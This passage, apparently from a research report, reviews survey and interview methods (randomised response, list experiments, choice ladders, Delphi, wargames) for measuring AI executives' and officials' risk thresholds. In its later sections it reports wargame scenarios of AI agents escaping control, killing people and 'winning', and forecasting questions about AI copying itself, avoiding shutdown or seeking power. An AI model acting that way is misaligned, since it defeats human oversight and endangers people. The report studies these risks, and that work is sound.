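*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) is the best test of these techniques against a known result. It used Mississippi's 2011 referendum on declaring in the state constitution that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44 per cent of likely voters opposed, but 58 per cent voted against. The researchers later surveyed 2,655 people whom official records listed as having voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. They compared the answers with the vote count in those counties,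 which was 65.3 per cent against.

The researchers tried a direct question, the coin version of randomised response, a list experiment and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, everyone rated the state's governor, but the interviewer reminded half of them that he had campaigned for the measure. The researchers took a lower rating from the reminded half as a sign of opposition to the measure.

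| Method | Average error in the estimated vote against | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | under 1% |
| Randomised response (coin) | 4.0 points too high | 13% |

Privacy in the strict sense can't explain the coin method's apparent success here. The interviewer told people to say "yes" if the coin came up heads or if they had voted for the measure. Anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" therefore revealed a vote against it, which was what people had been reluctant to admit. Voters may have felt protected without working this out.

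Some people also failed to follow the instructions, and about 8 per cent said "no" to a practice question to which everyone should have said "yes". The same mistake on the real question would have inflated the estimated vote against, although Rosenfeld and colleagues did not find higher estimates in counties with more of these mistakes. When interviewers asked about the first coin toss, 65 per cent of those who answered reported heads, rather than the expected half. If the excess came from people who never tossed the coin, the estimated vote against would fall to 55 per cent, which is 10 points too low but still much closer than the direct question came.

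Mississippi was an extreme case, because the researchers looked for counties where people were likely to have hidden their votes. Blair and colleagues give a better idea of what is normal, comparing 264 list experiments from three decades with direct questions on the same subjects. Where researchers had expected people to under-report something, the direct figure was on average only 3.5 points lower than the list figure, according to the paper's later *Errata*. Where they had expected over-reporting, it was about 12 points higher. Questions about prejudice showed almost no bias.

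Staff who fear their employer may have more in common with citizens who fear their government. Using list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that people in authoritarian countries overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points on average and understated their criticism by about 8. An AI company can't imprison anyone, so these figures may be too high for its staff. But they could also be too low, because the list experiment in Mississippi recovered less than 9 of the 24 points that the direct question missed. If list experiments usually fall short by that much, the true biases are considerably larger than these averages.

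A more serious problem with the crosswise model is that it can produce false positives. Researchers had often judged these techniques by whether more people admitted to something, assuming that nobody confesses to what they haven't done. Höglinger and Diekmann tested that assumption by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection, both of which are very rare in Germany. Essentially no one said yes when asked directly, but the crosswise model produced estimates of 8 and 5 per cent.

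Careless answers could cause errors of this kind. If everyone picked "same" or "different" at random, the estimate would be 50 per cent whatever the true rate, so even a few people answering this way would raise a low estimate. With the birthday question above, an estimate of 8 per cent for something nobody has done would require about 16 per cent of respondents to answer at random. Höglinger and Diekmann investigated the errors and concluded that they probably had several causes.

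This casts doubt on much of the apparent success of the crosswise model. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas combined results for 141 questions and found that the model gave estimates 4.9 percentage points higher than direct questions on average. False positives alone could produce a gap of that size. In a survey of AI staff, they could produce a finding that eight per cent say their company would break its own risk limit when the true figure was zero, and that finding would make headlines.

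False positives can also make a technique look accurate when it isn't. In a further check on educational qualifications, Höglinger and Diekmann found that false positives almost exactly offset false negatives, so the total was right even though many individual classifications were wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues could compare only totals, so offsetting errors could partly explain the coin's success in Mississippi. Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* extended the search to list experiments.

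A researcher surveying AI staff could borrow the German safeguard by adding just one question to which the true answer is almost always "no", such as whether the respondent has ever had Chagas disease. If the technique produced an estimate well above zero for that question, the researcher would know not to trust a similar figure for the statement about risk limits.

### How many respondents the techniques need

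Techniques that hide individual answers add noise, so the researcher needs more respondents to compensate. The table gives margins of error at 95 per cent confidence, assuming that 30 per cent of staff really agree with the statement and that everyone follows the instructions. The margin for the list experiment also assumes that the counts in each half of the sample have a standard deviation of 1.

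| Method | Margin with 200 respondents | Margin with 3,000 respondents | Respondents needed to match 200 direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6 points | 2 points | 200 |
| Crosswise model (birthday in two months) | 10 points | 3 points | 500 |
| Randomised response (coin) | 13 points | 3 points | 870 |
| Randomised response (Warner's spinner, p = 0.7) | 17 points | 4 points | 1,450 |
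| List experiment | 28 points | 7 points | 3,800 |

The figures for Warner's spinner come from his formula for the variance of the estimate, where π is the true share and n the number of respondents:

variance = π(1 − π) / n + p(1 − p) / (n × (2p − 1)²)

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty from asking a sample of people. The second comes from the spinner and accounts for 86 per cent of the total in this example. In the list experiment, the noise comes from the harmless statements and from showing the sensitive one to only half the respondents.

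If a list experiment with 200 respondents estimated that 30 per cent agreed with a sensitive statement, the result would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from almost nobody to more than half. Showing every respondent two lists of harmless statements, with the sensitive one added to only one list, roughly halves the variance and reduces the margin of error to about 20 percentage points. A method that uses known totals, such as election results, cut the variance by 88 per cent in one application, but no such totals exist for opinions inside AI companies.

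A noisy technique is worth using only if it removes more error than it adds. With 200 respondents, Warner's spinner beats a direct question if sensitivity bias would distort the direct answers by more than about 8 points, and a list experiment does so only above about 14. Larger samples reduce the bias needed to justify either technique. By Blair and colleagues' corrected figures, a list experiment is better if the bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents or 3.9 points with 2,000. For Warner's spinner with 3,000 respondents, about 2 points would be enough. These comparisons ignore false positives, which would raise all of the figures.

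These techniques could therefore be reasonable to use in a company with thousands of staff or a large government department, but they are nearly useless for a dozen executives or ministers. Suppose that four of a company's twelve executives agree with the statement and all twelve use Warner's spinner. On average about five will say "yes", but it wouldn't be unusual for three or seven to do so. Three would give an estimate of minus 13 per cent, and seven would give 71 per cent. Interviewing every executive wouldn't solve this, because the spinner would still add noise. A direct question would give an exact count if all twelve answered truthfully.

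Small groups also get less protection. If a survey of twelve executives produced a reliable estimate that 100 per cent of them gave a particular answer, everyone would know what each of them had said. The Bayesian truth serum also works less well in small groups, because one person's answer can noticeably change the shares that determine everyone's score. Researchers have developed versions for small populations, but a reward such as a charity donation or a modest payment is unlikely to sway a minister whose career depends on the answer.

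### From yes-or-no answers to a risk threshold

The statement about releasing a model is also vague, because "its own risk limit" could mean almost anything at companies that have never published a probability of harm they would accept. To find the threshold itself, a researcher has to put a number in the statement, for example by dividing the staff at random into five groups and giving each group a different number. One group would see "My employer would release a model that it believed had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 10,000 people within five years." The other groups would see 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

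Agreement should fall as the risk rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shares who agree are 80, 65, 45, 25 and 10 per cent. Agreement drops below half between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and drawing a straight line between those two points on a logarithmic risk scale puts the crossing at about 1 in 1,800. That is the staff's median estimate of the risk at which their employer would hold a model back, and the researcher has obtained it without asking anyone to name a probability.

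The drawback is that each group needs a full sample of its own. For a margin of 10 points at each of the five levels, a direct question would need about 480 respondents in total, the crosswise model 1,100, Warner's spinner 3,000 and a list experiment 7,700. Even then, if all the shares were 10 points too high or too low, the true crossing could be anywhere from about 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 560. If only a third of staff replied, as with the psychologists, the researcher would have to invite around 9,000 people to use Warner's spinner. The researcher would probably have to combine staff from several developers, and the result would then describe the industry rather than any one company.

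Warner suggested a way to estimate how incomes are distributed with fewer respondents, in which each person gives a separate randomised answer for every income band. AI staff could likewise give a separate randomised answer for each of the five risk levels. But each extra answer reveals a little more about the person who gives it. If an engineer's true answer was the same at every level and she said "yes" five times, the probability that her true answer is "yes" would rise from 30 to 97 per cent.

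The researcher can manage with fewer respondents by fitting a single curve to all five groups, since agreement should never rise as the risk increases. False positives matter most at the high-risk end of that curve, where hardly anyone should agree. If 8 per cent of staff appeared to believe that their employer would release a model with a 1 in 10 chance of killing thousands of people, the researcher would need the Chagas question to judge whether any of them really did.

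Even honest staff are only predicting what their employer would do, and these techniques don't reduce hypothetical bias. A company might therefore release a model at a level of risk where its staff expected it to hold back.

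## Inferring a threshold from choices and structured interviews

Indirect questions need hundreds of respondents, so they are little help with a company board or the handful of people who advise a minister. An interviewer can instead give each person a series of concrete choices between releasing a model and delaying it, and see where the answers change. This way, respondents don't have to name an acceptable probability of disaster.

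### A worked interview

Suppose the interviewee is a senior executive at an AI developer with a new model ready for release. The interviewer asks her to imagine that, according to her own risk team, releasing it now would add a certain probability of an event that kills 10,000 people within five years. A six-month delay would remove this added risk but cost the company $2 billion. The interviewer repeats the question with different probabilities to form a choice ladder.

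| Question | Added risk | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | Delay |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Release |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Release |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | Delay |
| 5 | 1 in 300 | Delay |
| 6 (half an hour later) | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| 7 | 1 in 1,000 | Delay |

Questions 1 and 2 check that her threshold lies in this range. If she chose to release even at 1 in 10, she would either have an extremely high threshold or not believe the scenario, and the interviewer would need to find out which before going on. Questions 3 to 5 narrow the range, after which her threshold appears to lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300.

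Her answer to question 7 contradicts her answer to question 3. The interviewer should ask what she was picturing each time. If asked which answer is right, she may just pick the one that sounds better. She might say that at first she assumed a rival would release a similar model during the delay, and later assumed that everyone would wait. Then she has two thresholds, and the interviewer should run the ladder once for each, specifying what the rival does. If she can't explain the change, the interviewer knows only that she released at 1 in 10,000 and delayed at 1 in 300. This leaves a thirtyfold range for her threshold, but still rules out both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

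The first figure she hears can influence her answers to the rest. A risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds small after 1 in 10 and alarming after 1 in a million. Running the ladder downwards on one day and upwards on another would show how much the order matters.

Her choices also imply a price for each death avoided, which the interviewer can read back to her. She declined to spend $2 billion to avoid an average of 10 deaths, or $200 million each, when she chose to release at 1 in 1,000, but she agreed to spend it to avoid an average of 33, or $60 million each, when she chose to delay at 1 in 300. She may think a figure in that range is reasonable, or she may realise that she was thinking about whether the company would survive the scandal.

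Another check uses the threshold formula from earlier. If she says the disaster would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 100, which is several times higher than her choices imply. Medical researchers made a similar comparison with 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists. They asked each participant at what probability of tuberculosis they would treat a patient, and how they weighed the harms of the disease against the risks and cost of treatment. The researchers then calculated the threshold those weights implied.

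### Varying several things at once

A choice ladder changes only the risk, but the executive's decision would also depend on the length of the delay, the lost revenue and the progress of rivals. Running a separate ladder for every combination would take days. In a discrete choice experiment, the researcher varies the risk and these other factors together. Economists often use this method to study what people value in products and health care.

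Each question describes the four features and asks whether the respondent would release or delay. With three levels of each feature there are 81 possible descriptions, and the researcher might show each person a dozen. The selection matters, because if long delays always came with high risks, nobody could tell which of the two had influenced the answers. The researcher then fits an equation to everyone's choices. With invented numbers, it might be

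log-odds of delaying = −1 + 2r − 0.2m − 0.4v − c

Here r is the number of factors of ten by which the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, m is the delay in months, v is the lost revenue in billions of dollars, and c is 1 if a rival is about to release a similar model and 0 if not. The threshold is the risk at which respondents are equally likely to choose either option, which makes the log-odds zero. For a three-month delay that costs $1 billion, with no rival about to release, the threshold is an r of 1, or a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a rival is about to release, it rises to an r of 1.5, or about 1 in 300.

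The equation also shows that respondents give a month of delay the same weight as half a billion dollars of lost revenue, and a rival's imminent release the same weight as five months of delay. A regulator could use these trade-offs to estimate how far a rule that held back every developer would lower the industry's thresholds.

A dozen answers from one person are too few to estimate the equation well, so the researcher needs at least several dozen respondents. The result is an average across them, and a company's managers may weigh the four factors differently from the chief executive. Because all four change at once, respondents may find it harder to see which answer looks cautious. But the choices are still hypothetical, and an executive who wants to mislead the researcher can choose "delay" every time.

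### Several measurements of the same threshold

An interviewer's choice of method matters mainly if different methods give different answers for the same person. Researchers have tested whether they do on jurors, who also have to act on an uncertain belief. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 per cent.

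*On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt* (Dhami, 2008) compared three ways of finding the probability of guilt at which people would convict. One was to ask them for it, and another was to calculate it using decision theory. In the third, the membership function method, people rate how well each of a series of percentages expresses the standard. The three methods gave significantly different thresholds, and people's thresholds on one method were uncorrelated with their thresholds on the others. Yet all three predicted people's verdicts equally well. Dhami suggests that they may capture different aspects of reasonable doubt.

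A later experiment found that the methods agreed to some extent but could also produce very different thresholds. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson gave 200 staff of a British pharmaceutical company definitions of the standard, two of which American courts use. People who read about proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act gave an average threshold of 89 per cent when asked directly and 95 per cent by the membership function method. For doubt that would make a reasonable person hesitate, the averages were 40 and 79 per cent. Across both groups, the correlation between the two measures was 0.5.

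A misunderstanding may explain part of the 39-point gap. In the direct question, the second group had to say how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. Someone who answered "40 per cent" could have meant they would need to be at least 60 per cent sure of guilt. AI executives could make the same mistake if they were asked in one question how much risk they would accept and in another how sure they must be that a model is safe.

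Scurich (2012), in *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, inferred the threshold from verdicts instead. In one study, 156 American adults read a summary of a rape trial in eight stages. After each stage they rated the probability that the defendant was guilty and said whether they would convict. Scurich fitted a curve to the group's answers,

log-odds of convicting = a + b × rating

and took as the threshold the rating at which people were equally likely to convict or acquit, which is −a/b. This is how the result compares with the typical results of other methods, as Scurich summarises them:

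| Method | Probability of guilt needed to convict |
|---|---|
| Asking for it | Above 90% |
| Calculating it from how bad people say each kind of error is | About 50% |
| Inferring it from verdicts | Mostly 70–80% |

People therefore say they need more certainty than their verdicts imply. A juror who convicts at 75 per cent certainty accepts a 25 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, two and a half times the chance accepted at 90 per cent. If AI executives are similar, the risk they say they would accept will be lower than the risk their choices imply. Even the verdicts, however, were hypothetical and had no real consequences.

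It isn't clear which method is most accurate. Dane (1985), in *In Search of Reasonable Doubt*, used four methods to reconstruct the decisions of 168 students who had read a trial transcript. All four did better than chance. Calculating the threshold from decision theory was one of the two most accurate methods, even though it tends to give the threshold a court would find most embarrassing.

### Thresholds that move

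Scurich also found that the inferred threshold changed during the trial. As the prosecution's evidence came out, the average rating of guilt rose from 39 to 65 per cent and the threshold fell from 89 to 71 per cent. After the defence evidence, the rating fell to 53 per cent and the threshold rose to 79 per cent. In a second study of 113 people, a DNA match raised the average rating from 27 to 85 per cent, and the threshold dropped from 84 to 71 per cent. Scurich attributes this to people disliking close calls and adjusting their standard to avoid them.

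A simpler explanation is that the ratings were noisy. When the average rating is 39 per cent, someone who gives a rating of 85 has probably overstated their belief, and will be less ready to convict than the rating suggests. When the average is 65, a high rating is more likely to match what the juror believes. The inferred threshold would therefore fall as the average rose, even if every juror's real threshold stayed the same. In the first study, a fixed threshold of about 68 per cent would reproduce all eight of Scurich's figures to within four points if roughly 40 per cent of the variation in ratings was noise.

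If thresholds do move, reassuring test results would lower AI executives' estimates of the risk and also raise the level of risk they were willing to accept. Stated thresholds do seem to move after a decision. Scurich describes an experiment by Phillips (2002) in which people played an auditor who must report a company if there is "significant doubt" about its survival. Those who defined "significant" before deciding gave similar figures whatever they went on to decide, but those who defined it afterwards gave a low figure if they had reported the company and a high one if they hadn't. An interviewer should therefore ask about thresholds before the results for the next model arrive, and certainly before anyone decides whether to release it.

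Putting numbers in the question also seems to help. In an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), also cited by Scurich, mock jurors convicted less often under the criminal standard of proof than under the much weaker civil one when the standards were given as numbers, but equally often when they were given in words. Likewise, a company policy that tells a board to keep risk "acceptable" may have less effect than one that states a probability.

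### What doctors' decisions reveal

Medical researchers have used this kind of inference since at least the 1980s. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986) defines thresholds as the probabilities of disease at which clinicians choose to start tests or treatment, and calls them "derived" when researchers infer them from clinicians' decisions. More recently, researchers described patients with possible influenza, pneumonia and other common conditions to 200 clinicians, varied the probability of disease at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or treat it as confirmed. Because the probabilities covered a wide range, the researchers could plot the whole group's answers as a curve.

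*A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues, 1992) added a way to test whether anything other than the probability of disease affects the decision. A researcher could use the same test to check whether a rival's release date also influences AI executives who claim to look only at risk.

*How do physicians decide to treat* reports a survey in which 41 physicians read about patients with a blood clot in the lung or leukaemia, and more of them chose to treat when the benefits were larger relative to the harms. A model based on how much they would regret each mistake fitted their choices slightly better than the standard model. *The threshold model revisited* notes that doctors often act at probabilities above or below the threshold the standard theory recommends.

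Regret could matter at an AI company too. An executive might regret a disaster caused by her own model far more than one caused by a rival's, and hold back even when her model's calculated marginal risk is small. An interviewer can test this by keeping the total risk constant and changing only whose model causes the harm.

Some doctors resist a lower threshold because they misjudge its consequences. *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Apply Threshold Theory?* (Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi, 2010) reports that doctors in training sessions feared that halving the threshold for treating tuberculosis would double the number of patients they treated. That could happen only if many patients fell between the old threshold and the new one, but an accurate test leaves few patients with an intermediate probability of disease. An AI executive may similarly reject a strict threshold because she assumes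 it would halt every model. The interviewer should ask her how many of the company's past releases the threshold would have stopped.

### Protocols for expert groups

Researchers have developed several structured protocols for getting estimates from a group of experts, which aim to stop the loudest or most senior person from deciding the answer.

| Protocol | What the experts do | How their answers become one result |
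|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer privately in several rounds, and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons in between | The researcher takes the median or mean of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Give a private estimate and range, discuss the differences, then answer privately again | The researcher averages the second answers |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Give private estimates, then discuss them with a facilitator | The group agrees on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe |
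| Cooke's method | Give ranges for the unknown quantity and for test questions whose answers the researcher knows | The researcher gives more weight to experts who did well on the test questions |

In Cooke's method, an expert might give ranges for ten test questions and say that she is 90 per cent sure of each. If nine of the ranges contain the true answer, her confidence matches her accuracy. If only four do, she is overconfident, and her estimate of the unknown quantity gets little or no weight. Narrow ranges get more weight than wide ones, as long as they are accurate.

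All four protocols are designed to estimate facts, such as how often a dam will fail. A risk threshold is a value judgement, so it has no true answer. A director who would stop training at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and one who would stop at 1 in 10 may agree on every fact, and no test question can show whose view deserves more weight. Averaging estimates makes sense because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but averaging two directors' thresholds produces a number that neither of them holds. Agreement is also harder to interpret. Dam experts who converge between rounds may have learned from each other, whereas directors who converge may simply have noticed what the chief executive wants.

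Parts of the protocols are still useful for thresholds, particularly the exact definitions, the private answers and the chance to revise after hearing other people's reasons. Cooke's method could also help estimate whether a company would really halt. Unlike the risk a director would accept, which is a value judgement, what the company does is a fact that may eventually become known. A researcher could ask staff to predict several of the company's decisions over the next few months, then give more weight to the views of those who predicted well on whether it would halt.

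### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with AI experts to estimate risks rather than thresholds. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each kind, they spread their probability over five levels of harm. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

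If organisations carry on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the most severe risks, the highest figure Saeri and colleagues report is 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues say that they chose 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The experts did not endorse it as a limit, and nobody asked them what risk they would accept. The definition of "catastrophic" is also very broad. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the definition's financial figure. Two experts who both answered 15 per cent could therefore have had very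 different disasters in mind.

### Changing a belief and changing a decision

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

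The two groups barely changed their estimates. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But on average they expected the answer to one of these questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. A board that spends an afternoon on its own disagreement will probably understand it better but not settle it.

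In *Conditional Trees*, a related project at the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually. They asked each person to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then to name events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would substantially change that estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their own estimates. A question scores poorly on this measure if the event is very unlikely, even if it would transform someone's view. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

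One of the more informative questions was whether, by 2050, a developer would have to disable an AI system at a cost of more than $5 million because it had sought power, for example by acquiring resources or hacking. An event like that would worry many executives, but it wouldn't necessarily make them stop.

Whether a finding would make someone halt depends on how close their risk estimate already was to their threshold. Suppose two directors would each halt at a risk of 2 per cent, and the first estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent and the second at 1.9 per cent. A worrying discovery that raises the first director's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, would not make her halt, but a minor finding that raises the second director's estimate to 2.1 per cent would make him do so.

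A decision can also change when the risk estimate doesn't. In the earlier example, the developer's threshold rose from 1 to 5 per cent because a rival would probably go ahead. An executive who puts the risk from her own model at 3 per cent would therefore stop if she heard that the rival had paused, even though she had learned nothing new about her model.

An estimate also doesn't show how much risk someone tolerates. Many of the institute's sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, even though the median was close to 1 in 1,000. An interviewer can adapt McCaslin and colleagues' method by changing the question from "What would shift your estimate?" to "What event, at least 10 per cent likely in the next two years, would make you vote to delay the next model?"

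### A protocol for one organisation

These methods can be combined into a procedure for a single developer or ministry. It is untested with AI decision-makers, but each step addresses a problem that has come up in other fields.

At a developer, the interviewer should talk to about eight people, including the chief executive, the heads of research, safety and product, the chief lawyer and two or three board members. At a ministry, the list would include the minister, the most senior official, the chief scientific adviser, the head of AI policy, the lawyer who would draft a binding order, and officials from the finance ministry and the security services. The interviewer should come from outside the organisation and promise not to tell anyone inside it who gave which answer.

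1. Talk first to the safety head and the lawyer, or their equivalents at a ministry, to find out who can stop a project, what stopping would involve and what it would cost. This makes the scenarios realistic.
2. Interview everyone separately within a few days, before they can compare answers and before any test results for the next model arrive. Ask for their estimate of the current risk, the highest risk they would accept, and how much worse a disaster would be than a delay. Then ask what risk the organisation's rules allow and what they think it would really do.
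3. Return a week later with the choice ladder, so that people are less likely to fit their choices to the number they gave before. Run it once with a rival about to overtake and once with every rival paused. For a ministry, replace the release decision with a choice between imposing a limit and waiting, and replace the rivals with other countries.
4. Bring the group together and show the anonymous ranges. Ask people to explain what they were assuming, with the most senior person speaking last, and then have everyone repeat the ladder privately.
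5. Combine the final answers using the organisation's real decision rule, such as a majority vote or a veto, and not by averaging them.

With an hour for each private interview and two hours for the meeting, this takes about 32 hours of senior people's time. The interviewer can build these checks into it:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Repeat one step of the ladder later in the interview | The answer changes and the respondent can't say why |
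| Offer a delay that removes the risk and costs nothing | The respondent still chooses to release |
| Raise the number of deaths from 10,000 to 1 million | The threshold stays the same |
| Ask how sure they must be that the model is safe, as well as what risk they accept | The two figures don't add up to 100 per cent |
| Ask how many of the last five releases the threshold would have stopped | The answer doesn't fit the risk estimates made at the time |
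| Compare the direct answer, the ladder and the calculated threshold | They differ by a factor of ten or more |

When an interviewer sees a warning sign, they should ask another question rather than press the respondent until the numbers agree. A respondent who gives the same threshold for 10,000 deaths and for a million may think that any disaster on that scale would put the company out of business, in which case the threshold concerns the company's survival more than the deaths. If the numbers still differ, the interviewer should report the whole range, along with the assumed behaviour of rivals and the date. Role-played decisions can then show whether respondents stay within that range when they have less time to think.

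## Crisis exercises and outside forecasts

An executive who tells an interviewer that she would delay a model at a risk of 1 in 300 is answering alone, with nothing at stake. In a crisis, she would be short of time, unsure what had happened and surrounded by colleagues with other priorities. Researchers can recreate some of these conditions by having officials or company staff act out a crisis and observing what they decide. They can also ask well-informed outsiders to predict what a company or government will do.

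### Exercises on advanced AI

In the game Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

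RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The players respond to a crisis, then to a second turn in which it usually gets worse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about AI agents that escape control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China.

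The AI Futures Project runs longer-range games that end with superintelligence, and one player has published an account of two of them. This is what happened in each exercise:

| Exercise | Who played | What the players faced | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Teams acting as governments and AI developers | A race towards very powerful AI | Companies generally raced; governments that were behind sometimes used force |
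| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts | A cyberattack that killed 26 people, later traced to uncontrolled AI agents | Tried to identify the attacker and shut down the machines most at risk |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Groups advising the US president | A $200 billion Chinese AI programme, then an American company's claim to have reached artificial general intelligence | Split between speeding up, countering China and seeking an agreement with it |
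| AI Futures Project, first game | Players acting as governments, AI developers and the AI systems | Approaching superintelligence, with an American government that was very worried about AI | Paused under an international agreement led by the United States |
| AI Futures Project, second game | The same roles | Approaching superintelligence, with a Chinese government that was very worried about AI | Failed to agree on a pause, and the AI systems won |

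Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that, according to the developers of Intelligence Rising, teams playing companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. This gap between stated and operative thresholds appeared even though the players had no shareholders to please and their jobs weren't at risk, so competition alone may be enough to produce it. But the players may also have been imitating what they believed real companies do, in which case the game is evidence of AI companies' reputation rather than their behaviour. The facilitators' experience is also more useful for identifying patterns than for measuring them, so we can't use it to estimate what share of teams would have paused at a given level of risk.

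In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the players' response depended more on who was to blame than on how bad the damage was. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible. An official's threshold for acting could therefore depend on the suspected culprit, and asking officials only about the probability and severity of harm would not reveal this. Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive action.

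These players were never asked to decide whether to pause AI development. All the players in the fourth run were current or former officials, but nine of the twelve in the third were junior analysts. It would be a mistake to treat all four runs as evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

The Two Moonshots scenario had no casualties. Players often recommended investment in AI and looser energy regulation to help American companies. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. All the players had received the same briefing, so the difference must have come largely from beliefs they already held, and a different group of players could have produced a different majority.

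The clearest pause came in the first AI Futures game, but the organisers had built it into the scenario by making the American government much more worried and more competent than the player thought realistic. The game is therefore no evidence that a real American government would pause, and is more useful as evidence of what a low threshold can achieve. In the second game China was just as worried, but it had much less computing power than the United States and little to offer an American government that did not share its concern. If real negotiations went the same way, a low American threshold could lead to a joint pause, while an equally low Chinese threshold might change very little. Two games can't establish this, and at least one other participant thought China could have played more boldly.

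### Designing an exercise to measure a threshold

RAND's exercises help governments identify the plans and tools they would need in a crisis, and most of the findings concern those plans and tools. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI, and discusses better disease surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities. Governments have also helped run exercises. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, which drew on it for its *AI National Security Scenarios*.

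An exercise could measure a threshold if the organisers varied the danger at random. Suppose they ran the same scenario with 60 groups of officials, telling 20 that continued training carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more than 10,000 people, 20 that the chance was 1 in 1,000, and 20 that it was 1 in 100. Each group would then decide whether to impose a binding limit on training. If 10 per cent of groups imposed one at the lowest risk, 50 per cent at the middle risk and 85 per cent at the highest, the typical threshold would be around 1 in 1,000.

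The drawback is that a group of twelve people produces only one decision. With 20 groups at each level, the exercise would use 720 people, and the middle figure would still have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. RAND has worked on this scale. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the later total in the hundreds. But few of those players can have been senior officials, and runs of different scenarios can't be pooled. Even within the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. That made sense for their purpose, but an experiment on thresholds would have to keep everything except the risk the same.

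A single company could use a simpler design. The organisers would first ask each executive privately for a threshold, as in the interviews described earlier. During the exercise, a fictional risk team would raise its estimate in steps until the executives halted training. If the executives had named figures around 1 in 300 but carried on at 1 in 30, the organisers could repeat the exercise without a rival to see whether competition explained the difference. The organisers would also have to decide whether to list a pause among the options, since listing it might suggest the answer, but without it the executives might not think of pausing in time.

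### Restraint in nuclear war games

There is a longer record of officials playing out decisions about nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of 26 games, held between 1958 and 1972, in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The records include discussions in which players explained their decisions afterwards. Players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

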